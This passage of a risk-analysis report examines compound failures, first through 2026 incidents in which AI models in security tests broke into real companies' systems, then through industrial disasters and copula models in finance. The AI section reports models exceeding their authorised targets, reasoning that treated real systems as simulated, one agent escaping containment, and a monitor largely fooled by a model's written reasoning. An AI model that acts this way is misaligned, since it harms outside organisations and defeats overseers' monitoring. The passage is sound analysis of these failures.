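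The misconfiguration clearly contributed, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the evaluations had been isolated from the internet. The models' part is harder to judge. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. Six weeks later the company withdrew that assessment. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

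The evidence for bias is strong in the Mythos 5 case. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real.

Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, to find out whether a better-behaved model would have avoided the harm. Mythos 5 held back from the next step in about 23% of replays, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 85%. Each replay covered only one step of a run that had more than 1,800, so the replays can't show how a full run would have ended. They do suggest that the breach would have been much less likely, though still possible, without the model's failure, so the misconfiguration alone probably would not have caused it. The evidence is stronger that the model's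 failure alone would not have caused it, because the model could not have reached outsiders from a sealed test.

Two causes are also not enough to explain these incidents. None of the instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, most of which was harmless reading of pages, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. A risk model that included only the pair of failures would leave out two easy ways to prevent these incidents.

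In the Mythos 5 incident, the bias that led the model to attack would also have largely disabled a safeguard against the attack. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that it uses elsewhere would have caught the incident. The monitor, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

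### Shared causes at other companies

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in a public repository. Irregular confirmed that the same security issues were behind the incidents involving the other AI companies' models. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

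The companies disagree about whether there was a second failure. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised that its targets were real, and that Google does not consider its behaviour misaligned. If Google is right, a well-behaved model can do this kind of harm when its surroundings are misleading enough, and the contrast is smaller than Anthropic's cases suggest. But Anthropic first reached a similar conclusion about its own models, and changed its mind only after much more detailed analysis.

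The number of incidents is also disputed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the companies' disclosures concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

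How an analyst should count these incidents depends on which probability they want to estimate. The whole series is close to a single observation of how often a testing company leaves internet access open. Each run with that access is a separate trial of whether a model will attack a real target, although the trials are correlated because models tend to share mistakes. If an analyst counted every break-in as an independent coincidence of two failures, such coincidences would look far more common among testing companies than the evidence supports.

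In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents internet access for a test, so that they could download tools. According to AISI's report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, and none of these actions is known to have harmed anyone. Models can therefore overstep their limits without a misconfiguration. OpenAI (2026) notes that AISI hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, so unclear instructions may again have contributed.

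In OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an agent escaped containment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Nobody had left access open. The model's behaviour caused the containment failure, so that behaviour and the failure were not independent.

### The Medicare breach and the cost of delay

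Some failures come after the initial damage. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay came after the breach, so it could only have made the consequences worse, for example by leaving a weakness open to other attackers or by preventing officials from warning patients. A slow warning does no harm when there is nothing to warn about, so its entire effect is interaction. The contrast is the harm from a breach with a late warning minus the harm from the same breach with a prompt one. The direct effects were minor, so that difference was probably small in this case, but the same three-month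 delay could matter much more after a theft of medical records.

In the multi-state models described earlier, such a delay lengthens the time spent in a weakened state. That time varied greatly in the security tests. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the third day after its test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January, but the company did not find it until August. Two of the organisations that its models attacked had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

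### The outages of November 2026

Failures can also happen close together without contributing to the same harm. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

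Coincidences like this are less surprising than they look. Suppose major outages happen independently and at random, once a week on average. A given week then has a 0.4% chance of five or more outages, but the chance that at least one week in a year has that many is about 17%.

The Associated Press describes one indirect connection. Organisations are hurrying to patch software flaws that AI has found, and hasty patches can themselves cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching, while Microsoft said that AI did not cause its own outage. If patching caused several of the outages, they would be dependent because they shared a cause. Showing that they also interacted would require further evidence, such as that one outage removed the backup for another. As with self-exciting processes, the dates alone can't distinguish interaction from a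 common cause.

### How incident databases record causes

Public databases would give an unreliable count of how often failures coincide. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, and its treatment of the Irregular cases illustrates the problem.

OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) refers to a misconfigured AI model and reports no damage. An entry from the same day, OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), apparently covers the same event but blames Irregular and reports changes to the victim's systems. Four days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta into one incident.

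All three summaries attribute the events to a configuration error. The summaries appeared in August, before Anthropic published its evidence of biased reasoning. A database that relies on early news reports will tend to record the first cause found, which is often the easiest to see, and will undercount incidents with several causes.

Some coding schemes allow more than one cause. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), Pittaras and McGregor describe a scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports. Annotators can assign several technical failures to one incident. They mark each as known or only potential because outsiders seldom know the exact causes. Two technical faults in one system may lie on the same route to harm, so even a complete count of incidents with multiple causes would not show how often failures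 occur on separate routes at the same time. There appears to be no published figure for the share of entries where this happened.

Selective reporting can make failures seem to occur together more or less often than they do. Suppose 1,000 uses of AI each have a 10% chance of a security failure and an independent 10% chance of a misalignment failure. On average, ten will have both failures, 90 only a security failure and 90 only a misalignment failure. If a database includes all ten joint cases, because they do the most visible harm, but only a tenth of the others, it will have ten joint entries and nine of each single failure. Of its 19 entries with a security failure, 53% will also have a misalignment failure, although the true figure is 10%.

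A database of all 190 cases would mislead in the opposite direction. Every entry without a security failure would have a misalignment failure, because uses with neither are not recorded. An analyst who looked only at the entries would conclude that each failure makes the other less likely. Correcting this error requires data on the 810 uses in which nothing went wrong, which incident databases exclude by design.

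Companies also choose what to look for and when to publish. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to Sabin, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until September. Irregular's own account gives no total.

### Frequencies at small scale

Company logs are better than public databases for estimating how often incidents occur, because they include runs without incidents. But the estimate depends heavily on which runs the analyst counts. Anthropic's first search found four incidents, involving six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents but counted seven harmful runs, or about one in 69 million. Irregular puts the rate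 at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

None of these figures is the probability of a breach when a model has accidental internet access. Calculating that probability would require the number of runs in which access was open, including those in which the model never used it. With that number, an analyst could compare models that are more and less prone to biased reasoning and estimate a contrast for small breaches.

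In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. If a sealed test would reduce both rates to zero, the contrast is 49 percentage points. But the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the real contrast is probably much smaller.

The 2026 cases could update a Bayesian network's estimate of how likely weak containment and a reckless model are to coincide during a security test. They provide no direct data on how likely a global catastrophe is when larger failures coincide, because none of them came close to one. None involved a war or a deliberate attack by people, so they don't cover most pairs of routes. Precursor analysis, which estimates the risk of rare accidents from lesser events, would need a separate model of the steps from a breached database to a catastrophe.

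The small-scale frequencies will also go out of date. Irregular says it has fixed the faults, and Anthropic now uses monitors that stop a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. The rate from early 2026 is therefore probably too high for the same tests today, and may be too low for more capable models in tests that nobody has checked.

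## Observed compound disasters: natural hazards striking industrial plants

The recorded AI incidents in which several things failed at once are few, recent and small. Industrial safety engineers have decades of such cases on record, including disasters. Many are natural-hazard triggered technological (Natech) accidents, in which an earthquake, flood or other natural event causes a fire, explosion or chemical release at an industrial site.

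These accidents matter for combined risk because one event can both cause the accident and disable the response. An earthquake that starts a refinery fire may also break the water mains. The fire and the loss of water are two contributing failures in the excess-risk identity. Firefighters can usually control a fire if they have water, and losing water does little harm when nothing is burning, so the interaction contrast is positive. The earthquake also makes the two failures coincide far more often than they would by chance.

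### Kocaeli, 1999: three fires and little water

A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the Turkish province of Kocaeli on 17 August 1999 and killed about 17,500 people. Girgin (2011), in *The natech events during the 17 August 1999 Kocaeli earthquake*, reconstructs events at the Tüpraş oil refinery near Izmit, mainly from interviews with safety managers who were there. Three fires started almost at once. Chemicals fell from warehouse shelves, a 115-metre chimney collapsed onto the crude-oil plant and broke 63 pipes, and sparks from the floating roofs of four tanks ignited the naphtha (a flammable petroleum liquid) stored inside.

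The earthquake also cut off the refinery's electricity and wrecked the pumping stations and pipes that supplied its water. Firefighters had only the water stored on site, some of which had sloshed out of open tanks, and weak diesel pumps to move it. Even so, after seven hours they had put out two of the burning tanks and had the other two under control. Then a pipe joint at the bottom of one tank failed, the fire spread, and that evening they gave up. The authorities evacuated everyone within 5 km, which stopped rescuers from searching collapsed buildings in the area. Crews put out the last tank on the fifth day.

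The lack of water probably made the fire much worse, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. Mains water, foam and foreign fire crews all arrived within a few days, so their effects are hard to separate, and the joint might have failed even with a full water supply. An earthquake in 1967 also started a major fire at the refinery, and staff put it out themselves, but the comparison is rough because the epicentre was about 80 km away and the refinery was much smaller then.

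### Fukushima, 2011: many generators and one wave

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant responded to the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 as its designers had intended, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started up to power the cooling systems, which were still needed because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. One of the plant's 13 diesel generators was out of service for maintenance.

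About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave that reached 14–15 metres came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres and left one generator working. Most of the generators needed seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the seawater pumps. The flooding seems to have spared the three air-cooled generators, but the switchgear that connected two of them to the plant was in a basement that flooded. The designers had varied how the generators were cooled without also separating the equipment they relied on.

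If 12 generators each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 11 would be about one in a billion trillion. That figure was irrelevant at Fukushima because the risk depended on how often a wave would be high enough to reach the pumps and switchgear.

Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi lost all power from the mains and generators. Three of those five also lost their batteries, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level or pressure in their reactors. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, as the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* recounts.

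The reactors also affected one another. Higo and Miura (2026) note in *Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method* that units competed for shared equipment and that high radiation interrupted outdoor work. A failure at one reactor therefore made a failure at another harder to contain. An analyst who assessed one reactor and multiplied the result by six would miss this interaction, which adds to the effect of the shared cause.

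Proximity also helped one reactor. The surviving generator belonged to Unit 6, and about 16 hours after the blackout, staff used it to power Unit 5 through a link installed years earlier. Such links existed only within pairs of units, so this one could not supply Units 1–4. The net interaction between reactors depends on both the harmful and the helpful effects, and a site's layout can change either.

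### Crosby, 2017: four layers of cooling and one flood

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped about a metre of rain on the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, some of which decompose and catch fire unless they are kept refrigerated. It had several ways to keep them cold, and the flood disabled all of them, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018).

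| Layer of protection | What the flood did |
|---|---|
| Refrigerated warehouses, each with a spare cooling unit | Workers switched off most of them as the water rose, and the flood then reached the main transformers |
| Emergency generators | They started automatically, but rising water forced workers to turn them off |
| Liquid nitrogen for emergency cooling | Water flooded the piping |
| Refrigerated trailers | Three of the nine could not reach high ground, and water threatened their fuel tanks |

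Those three trailers caught fire, and emergency crews later burned the other six deliberately. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes. Officials had kept a road open through the evacuation zone because hurricane relief needed it, so the storm increased people's exposure as well as causing the fire.

In 2013, Arkema assessed the risk of a power cut at the warehouses. It gave the safeguards four risk-reduction credits: two for the generators, one for the nitrogen and one for moving the peroxides elsewhere. The credits lowered the risk rating from intolerable to tolerable. When CSB repeated the assessment for a flood as high as Harvey's, none of the credits applied, because the water that cut the power also disabled the backups.

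To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that each credit represents a tenfold reduction in risk, that ordinary power cuts happen once every two years, and that a flood like Harvey's happens once in 1,000 years. Ordinary power cuts then cause 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 fires a year. Floods cause 0.001 fires a year, which is 20 times as many, although floods are 500 times rarer than power cuts.

CSB concluded that the safeguards could probably have coped with a 100-year flood, meaning one with a 1% chance of happening in any year. The original assessment team credited the safeguards against power cuts in general, but the credits were valid only for some causes.

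### Calculating the risk of several failures at once

Analysts estimate Natech risk by combining the frequency of the natural event with the damage it would do. A simple version for two storage tanks has five steps.

1. Estimate how often earthquakes of each intensity occur at the site. For illustration, let moderate ones have a frequency of 0.02 a year and severe ones 0.002.
2. Find the probability of damage at each intensity from a fragility curve. A common form is Φ[ln(x/m)/s], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, x is the intensity, m is the intensity at which half of such tanks fail, and s is the spread. If m is half the acceleration of gravity and s is 0.5, shaking at 0.22 of gravity damages 5% of tanks and shaking at 0.5 damages half.
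3. Calculate the probability of each combination of damaged tanks at that intensity.
4. Estimate the harm from each combination.
5. Multiply frequency, probability and harm, and add up the results over all intensities and combinations.

| | Moderate earthquake | Severe earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency per year | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Probability of damage to each tank | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Frequency of damage to one tank only | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
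| Frequency of damage to both tanks | 0.00005 | 0.00050 |

The two tanks fail together with a frequency of 0.00055 a year. Each tank fails with a frequency of 0.002 a year, so if the failures were independent, the probability of both failing in the same year would be 0.000004. Because the same earthquake hits both tanks, a double failure is almost 140 times as likely as that. Severe earthquakes account for 91% of double failures, though only one earthquake in eleven is severe.

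The table includes dependence but not interaction, which enters at step 4. Suppose that damage to one tank kills two people on average. If damage to both kills four, the expected toll is 0.008 deaths a year, the sum of the tolls for the separate tanks. If damage to both kills 20, because firefighters can't control two fires at once, the expected toll is 0.0168. An analyst who adds up the harm from each tank therefore assumes no interaction, however carefully the other steps account for both tanks being damaged at once.

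An earthquake that damages a tank can also disable the safeguards. Suppose the firefighting water fails in 1% of moderate earthquakes and 60% of severe ones, an average of about 6%. Applying that average to every earthquake that damages a tank gives a frequency of 0.0002 a year for tank damage without water. Using the separate failure rate for each intensity gives 0.0009, more than four times as high, because the earthquakes that damage tanks also tend to cut off the water. Misuri and Cozzani (2022), in *An innovative framework for chemical and process facilities*, argue that most methods consider only direct damage to equipment. Their framework adds accidents that begin with the loss of utilities and auxiliary systems, as at Crosby.

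RAPID-N, an online tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2017), combines estimates of damage and consequences, using fragility curves based on records of damage in past disasters. Girgin and Krausmann used it in *Case-Study Application I* to assess several units of a plant on Izmit Bay at once, for a predicted Istanbul earthquake. Covering every combination of damaged units becomes impossible as the number of units grows. The Tüpraş refinery had 45 tanks with floating roofs, which could be damaged in about 35 trillion different combinations. Analysts therefore have to group similar tanks or ignore unlikely combinations.

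Even estimates of the natural hazard alone can be badly wrong. A 1976 study of the Tüpraş site estimated that magnitude 7.5 earthquakes occurred every 125 years on average, but took 6.5–7.0 as the largest magnitude to expect in the tanks' 50-year life. At a constant rate, an event with a 125-year average interval has a 33% chance of occurring within 50 years, which is far too high to ignore when setting the expected maximum. At Crosby, long-serving employees could not remember floodwater deeper than two feet, but the nearest gauge had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994. If such floods really had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the probability of three or more in 23 years would be about 0.2%. Investigators looked at this gauge because of a flood, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker, but such floods were probably more frequent than the 100-year label implied.

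### Which hazards trigger or worsen others

Natural hazards can also cause one another. Gill and Malamud (2014), in *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, searched the literature for cases in which one of 21 hazards triggers another or makes it more likely, as when an earthquake sets off a landslide. They found such links for 90 of the more than 400 possible ordered pairs, or about a fifth, and case studies for 74 of those links.

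This matrix resembles a cross-impact matrix, but it is based on physical mechanisms and past events instead of forecasts. It has the same main limitation, since a link from earthquakes to landslides shows that the two tend to coincide, but not that they kill more people together than they would separately.

A later paper, *Hazard interactions and interaction networks* (Gill and Malamud, 2016), adds human activity and technological hazards. It also describes "catalysis" and "impedance", in which a third process strengthens or weakens a link between two others. For instance, deforestation can make heavy rain more likely to trigger a landslide. A table of pairs cannot represent this effect, which needs a three-way term.

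Zscheischler and colleagues classify compound weather and climate events into four types by how they combine. These types have plausible counterparts in AI, shown here with invented examples.

| Type | Natural example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an existing condition makes a hazard worse | Heavy rain on saturated soil | A model misbehaves while its monitoring is down |
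| Multivariate: several hazards strike one place at the same time | Wind and flooding from one storm | One stolen model enables both a cyberattack and a disinformation campaign |
| Temporally compounding: hazards follow one another | A second flood before repairs finish | A second cyberattack before hospitals recover from the first |
| Spatially compounding: connected places suffer at the same time | Heatwaves in several major farming regions | Companies in many countries rely on the same faulty model |

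The types are useful as a checklist because each requires different data. For successive events, an analyst needs to know how long recovery takes. For connected places, the analyst needs to know what the places share and how much they depend on one another.

### Whether combined disasters do more damage

Disaster records, unlike AI records, allow a direct test of superadditivity. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Reclassifying historical disasters*, classed about 19% of 16,535 disasters since 1900 as involving several hazards, and these caused 59% of economic losses. A disaster with two hazards would do more damage than a disaster with one even if the damage simply added up, so these figures suggest a large interaction but do not establish one.

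Counting hazards instead of disasters gives a fairer comparison. Jäger, de Ruiter and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn about multi-hazard impacts from global disaster records?*, studied disasters from 2000 to 2018 in EM-DAT, an international database. They grouped hazards that struck overlapping areas within three months of each other into multi-hazard events. These events included 61% of hazards but accounted for 69% of deaths, 78% of economic damage and 83% of the people affected. Per hazard, they killed about 1.4 times as many people as hazards that struck alone, did 2.3 times as much damage and affected three times as many people.

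These ratios depend on the definition. If we count only disasters that EM-DAT lists with several hazards, they contain 43% of hazards but 40% of the people affected, so the excess in people affected disappears. The broader definition may also create some of the excess. A large disaster covers more ground, so it is more likely to overlap with another. Severe storms may also be more likely to cause floods. In both cases, severity would cause the hazards to coincide, rather than result from it.

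Jäger and colleagues then compared the average impact of a pair of hazards with the sum of the two hazards' average impacts when each occurred alone. They had enough data for eight comparisons.

| Pair of hazards | Deaths | People affected | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive floods | More than the sum | More than the sum | Too few records |
| Extreme wind and flood | No clear difference | Less than the sum | No clear difference |
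| Flood and landslide | Less than the sum | No clear difference | Too few records |
| Earthquake and landslide | Too few records | No clear difference | Too few records |

Only two of the eight results are superadditive, and both come from successive floods. A plausible mechanism is that the first flood saturates the ground and weakens buildings. Two results fall below the sum. For people affected by wind and flood, this may be because both hazards strike the same area, and people hit by both are counted only once. A yes-or-no measure of catastrophe has a similar ceiling, because it cannot rise further once a society has collapsed.

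Finding "no clear difference" is weak evidence of no interaction. A few enormous disasters dominate the averages, so a large effect could easily go undetected. The database also leaves out most small disasters, which makes the average for single hazards too high and may hide some of the extra damage from combined hazards. Double counting would have the opposite effect. Jäger and colleagues added the figures together when two hazards had separate records, and they found two Icelandic earthquakes with identical damage totals, which suggests that some losses may be recorded twice. Pairs of floods probably come from separate records more often than other pairs do, so this error may affect the two superadditive results most.

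These results undermine the assumption that combined disasters are generally worse than the sum of their parts. Anyone who claims that two AI risks are superadditive should have a specific mechanism in mind, comparable to saturated ground or a missing water supply. The results don't imply that a quarter of AI failure pairs are superadditive, since neither the hazards nor the comparisons are a random sample.

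### Applying the method to AI

A fragility curve is useful because tanks of one design respond to shaking in much the same way for decades, and engineers can inspect the damage after each earthquake. AI systems change much faster. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions more than halved from one model to its successor. AI failures also have no agreed measure of intensity comparable to ground acceleration, so analysts can't plot the failure rates of a monitor, a security team and a government agency against the same scale.

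Adversaries pose a deeper problem because they can choose when to act. Suppose an international crisis is under way 2% of the time. On average, 2% of randomly timed cyberattacks would fall during a crisis, but attackers who waited for one could make every attack coincide with it. Even if the number of attacks and the interaction contrast stayed the same, the excess risk would be 50 times as high. Natech models don't need to represent this choice, because the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on whether the fire brigade is busy.

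Natural hazards also change somewhat over time. Germany's environment agency noted that RAPID-N did not yet account for climate change (Umweltbundesamt, 2019). But a flood frequency that drifts over decades is still much easier to estimate than the behaviour of attackers who study the defences.

Assessors would have exposed the problem at Crosby by going through the safeguards for each event that could start an accident and removing credit from any that the same event would disable. This check requires no frequencies or curves. An AI developer could do the same for the theft of an administrator's login. If that login also controls the monitor, the activity logs, the alerts to staff and the means of shutting a model down, none of these four safeguards earns credit against the theft, though they may work well against an ordinary malfunction.

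AI developers should trace what each safeguard depends on, because a safeguard can fail through its supporting equipment, as the air-cooled generators at Fukushima did when their switchgear failed. One backup that shares no dependencies with the others can be more useful than several that have dependencies in common. Unit 6's generator, for example, eventually supplied two reactors.

The arithmetic of combinations also applies to AI, provided that the analyst estimates harm separately for each combination and estimates each safeguard's chance of failure given the event that started the accident. Most of the inputs would be ranges based on judgement, but experiments could supply some of them, such as how often a monitor misses a violation when the agent is under pressure. Such a measurement would serve as a fragility curve for one model and one set of tools, and the developer would have to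 repeat it whenever either changed or attackers found a new method.

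## Finance and insurance: correlated extremes and the Gaussian copula

A recession makes many loans fail at once, just as an earthquake makes many storage tanks fail at once. Banks and insurers have far more data on such failures than anyone has on AI catastrophes. Even so, *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) points out that they can often estimate each loss reasonably well but find it much harder to estimate how losses depend on one another. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many of them used a model called the Gaussian copula to represent this dependence.

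### Separate distributions and a rule for joining them

Insurers can use a copula, which joins separate probability distributions into one, to price annuities that keep paying the surviving spouse after the other dies. Insurers normally treated the two deaths as independent, but losing a spouse raises a person's own risk of dying ("broken heart" syndrome). *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how three researchers used a copula in the 1990s to link the spouses' life expectancies, which lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

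By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution consists of separate distributions and a copula. For two quantities X and Y,

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

F and G are the separate distributions of X and Y, and they turn each value into a percentile. C is the copula, which gives the probability that both quantities are at or below those percentiles. If X and Y are independent, this probability is the product of the two percentiles. A modeller can change C without changing F or G.

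The Gaussian copula takes its C from the normal distribution, the bell curve. To simulate two contributing failures that each have a probability of 0.10, a program draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation. Each failure occurs if its number falls in the lowest tenth of the bell curve. The probability that both failures occur is 0.01 with a correlation of zero and 0.032 with a correlation of 0.5.

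That correlation is between the hidden numbers. The correlation between the failures is (0.0324 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.25. An analyst who measured 0.25 in a record of failures and used it as the copula's correlation would get a joint probability of 0.019, two-fifths too low.

### How often extremes coincide

The tail-dependence coefficient measures whether extreme values of two quantities keep occurring together, however far out one looks. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard definition:

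λ = limit, as r approaches 1, of P(X > xᵣ given Y > yᵣ),

where each quantity has a probability r of being below its threshold, xᵣ or yᵣ. The coefficient depends only on the copula.

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. The t copula is similar but comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Its coefficient is

λ = 2 × T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)]),

where ρ is the correlation, ν is the number of degrees of freedom (the fewer there are, the heavier the tails) and T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, λ is about 0.25. The table shows the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, with a correlation of 0.5 in both columns.

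| How rare each extreme is | Gaussian copula | t copula with 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The t copula differs from the Gaussian copula because it multiplies both hidden numbers by the same random factor. When that factor is large, as in a turbulent month on the markets, both numbers are likely to be extreme. Even with a correlation of zero, this t copula has a tail dependence of about 0.08.

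It is hard to distinguish the Gaussian copula from the t copula using ordinary data. In 1,000 months of records, each quantity would reach its one-in-ten level in about 100 months. Both would reach it in the same month about 32 times under the Gaussian copula and 38 times under the t copula, a difference that chance alone could produce. For one-in-1,000 failures, however, the t copula makes both failures occurring together about five times as likely, so the excess risk for any given interaction contrast is also about five times as high.

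*NatPar* (2026) compares two copulas for insurance against regional temperature extremes. Replacing a Gaussian copula with a t copula made the insurer's most extreme losses more common, even though the correlation and each region's temperature distribution stayed the same.

### Pooled loans and safe slices

Finance adopted the method in stages. According to MacKenzie and Spears, Oldrich Vasicek developed the first such model between 1987 and 1991 to estimate losses on a pool of loans, and J.P. Morgan used the same approach in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. Neither described the model as a copula. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, made the connection explicit. Li treated a borrower's default much as an actuary treats a death. He used market data such as bond prices to estimate how long each borrower would survive, then joined the survival times with a copula.

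Banks used the Gaussian copula to price collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and rating agencies used it to rate them. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds divided into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates tranching with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of defaulting. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. The middle column below links the two defaults using a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5.

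| | Interaction contrast | Independent defaults | Copula correlation of 0.5 | Bonds always default together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the senior tranche fails | 1 | 1% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Chance that the junior tranche fails | −1 | 19% | 16.8% | 10% |
| Expected share of the pool lost | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The excess-risk identity explains all three rows. The senior tranche is like a pair of redundant safeguards, so all of its risk comes from the joint state. Dependence raises that risk, lowers the junior tranche's risk by the same amount, and leaves the pool's expected loss unchanged.

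Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and the default correlation within a pool was 20%. The senior tranche of each pool, which lost money only if the pool lost more than 12% of its value, was rated AAA, the top rating. Its rating fell to the A range at a correlation of 40% and to the BBB range at 60%. The rating fell even though the expected payoff barely changed, because a top rating allows for so little risk that a small increase is enough to lose it.

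Repackaging the tranches made errors much more costly. Coval and colleagues pooled the middle tranches of the 40 CDOs and divided the new pool into tranches. The new pool's middle tranche also earned a AAA rating, but its expected payoff dropped by a quarter when the default correlation within the original pools rose from 20% to 60%.

By 2006, other structured products made up 55% of the collateral in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), up from 2.6% in 1998. Much of this collateral came from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Each pool tended to hold mortgages from similar places and years, so a regional fall in house prices would affect many of them at once.

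When house prices fell, more borrowers defaulted than investors had expected, and lenders recovered less from each default. In 2007, the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans, and 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 went from AAA to junk. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

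### Whether the formula was to blame

In a 2009 *Wired* article, the journalist Felix Salmon blamed Li's formula for the financial crisis. The formula's mathematics does not depend on what is failing, so a 2010 INFORMS viewpoint article's objection to the analogy between companies and people is weak. Shah and Steinhardt identify the technical problem in *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)*. If one debt is in its worst 0.1% of outcomes, the model makes it very unlikely that another is too, but in reality the two often go bad together.

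However, the Gaussian copula's tail dependence is zero only in the limit, and a user can compensate at any one level by raising the correlation. At the one-in-1,000 level, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.8 gives the same 26% as the t copula with a correlation of 0.5. But the higher correlation causes errors at other levels. At the one-in-ten level, it gives 56% instead of the t copula's 38%.

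Traders made a similar adjustment. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that, to match market prices, traders always had to assume a higher correlation for the highest tranches of a CDO than for the middle ones. A correct model would have matched the prices of all the tranches with a single correlation, because they all depended on the same pool of assets.

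A second explanation is that the models used the wrong default probabilities. Lenders had little history of subprime defaults, and the market had grown during an economic expansion, when few borrowers defaulted. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, raising each bond's chance of default from 5% to 10% halved the expected payoff of the repackaged middle tranche, a larger loss than tripling the correlation caused. Even a correct copula would not have protected an investor who underestimated the separate risks by that much.

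The correlations were just as hard to measure. In the late 1990s, banks commonly used the correlation between companies' share prices as a stand-in. Later they used the Gaussian copula itself to infer correlations from the market prices of CDOs. These estimates reflected what other traders were paying, and most of those traders used the same model.

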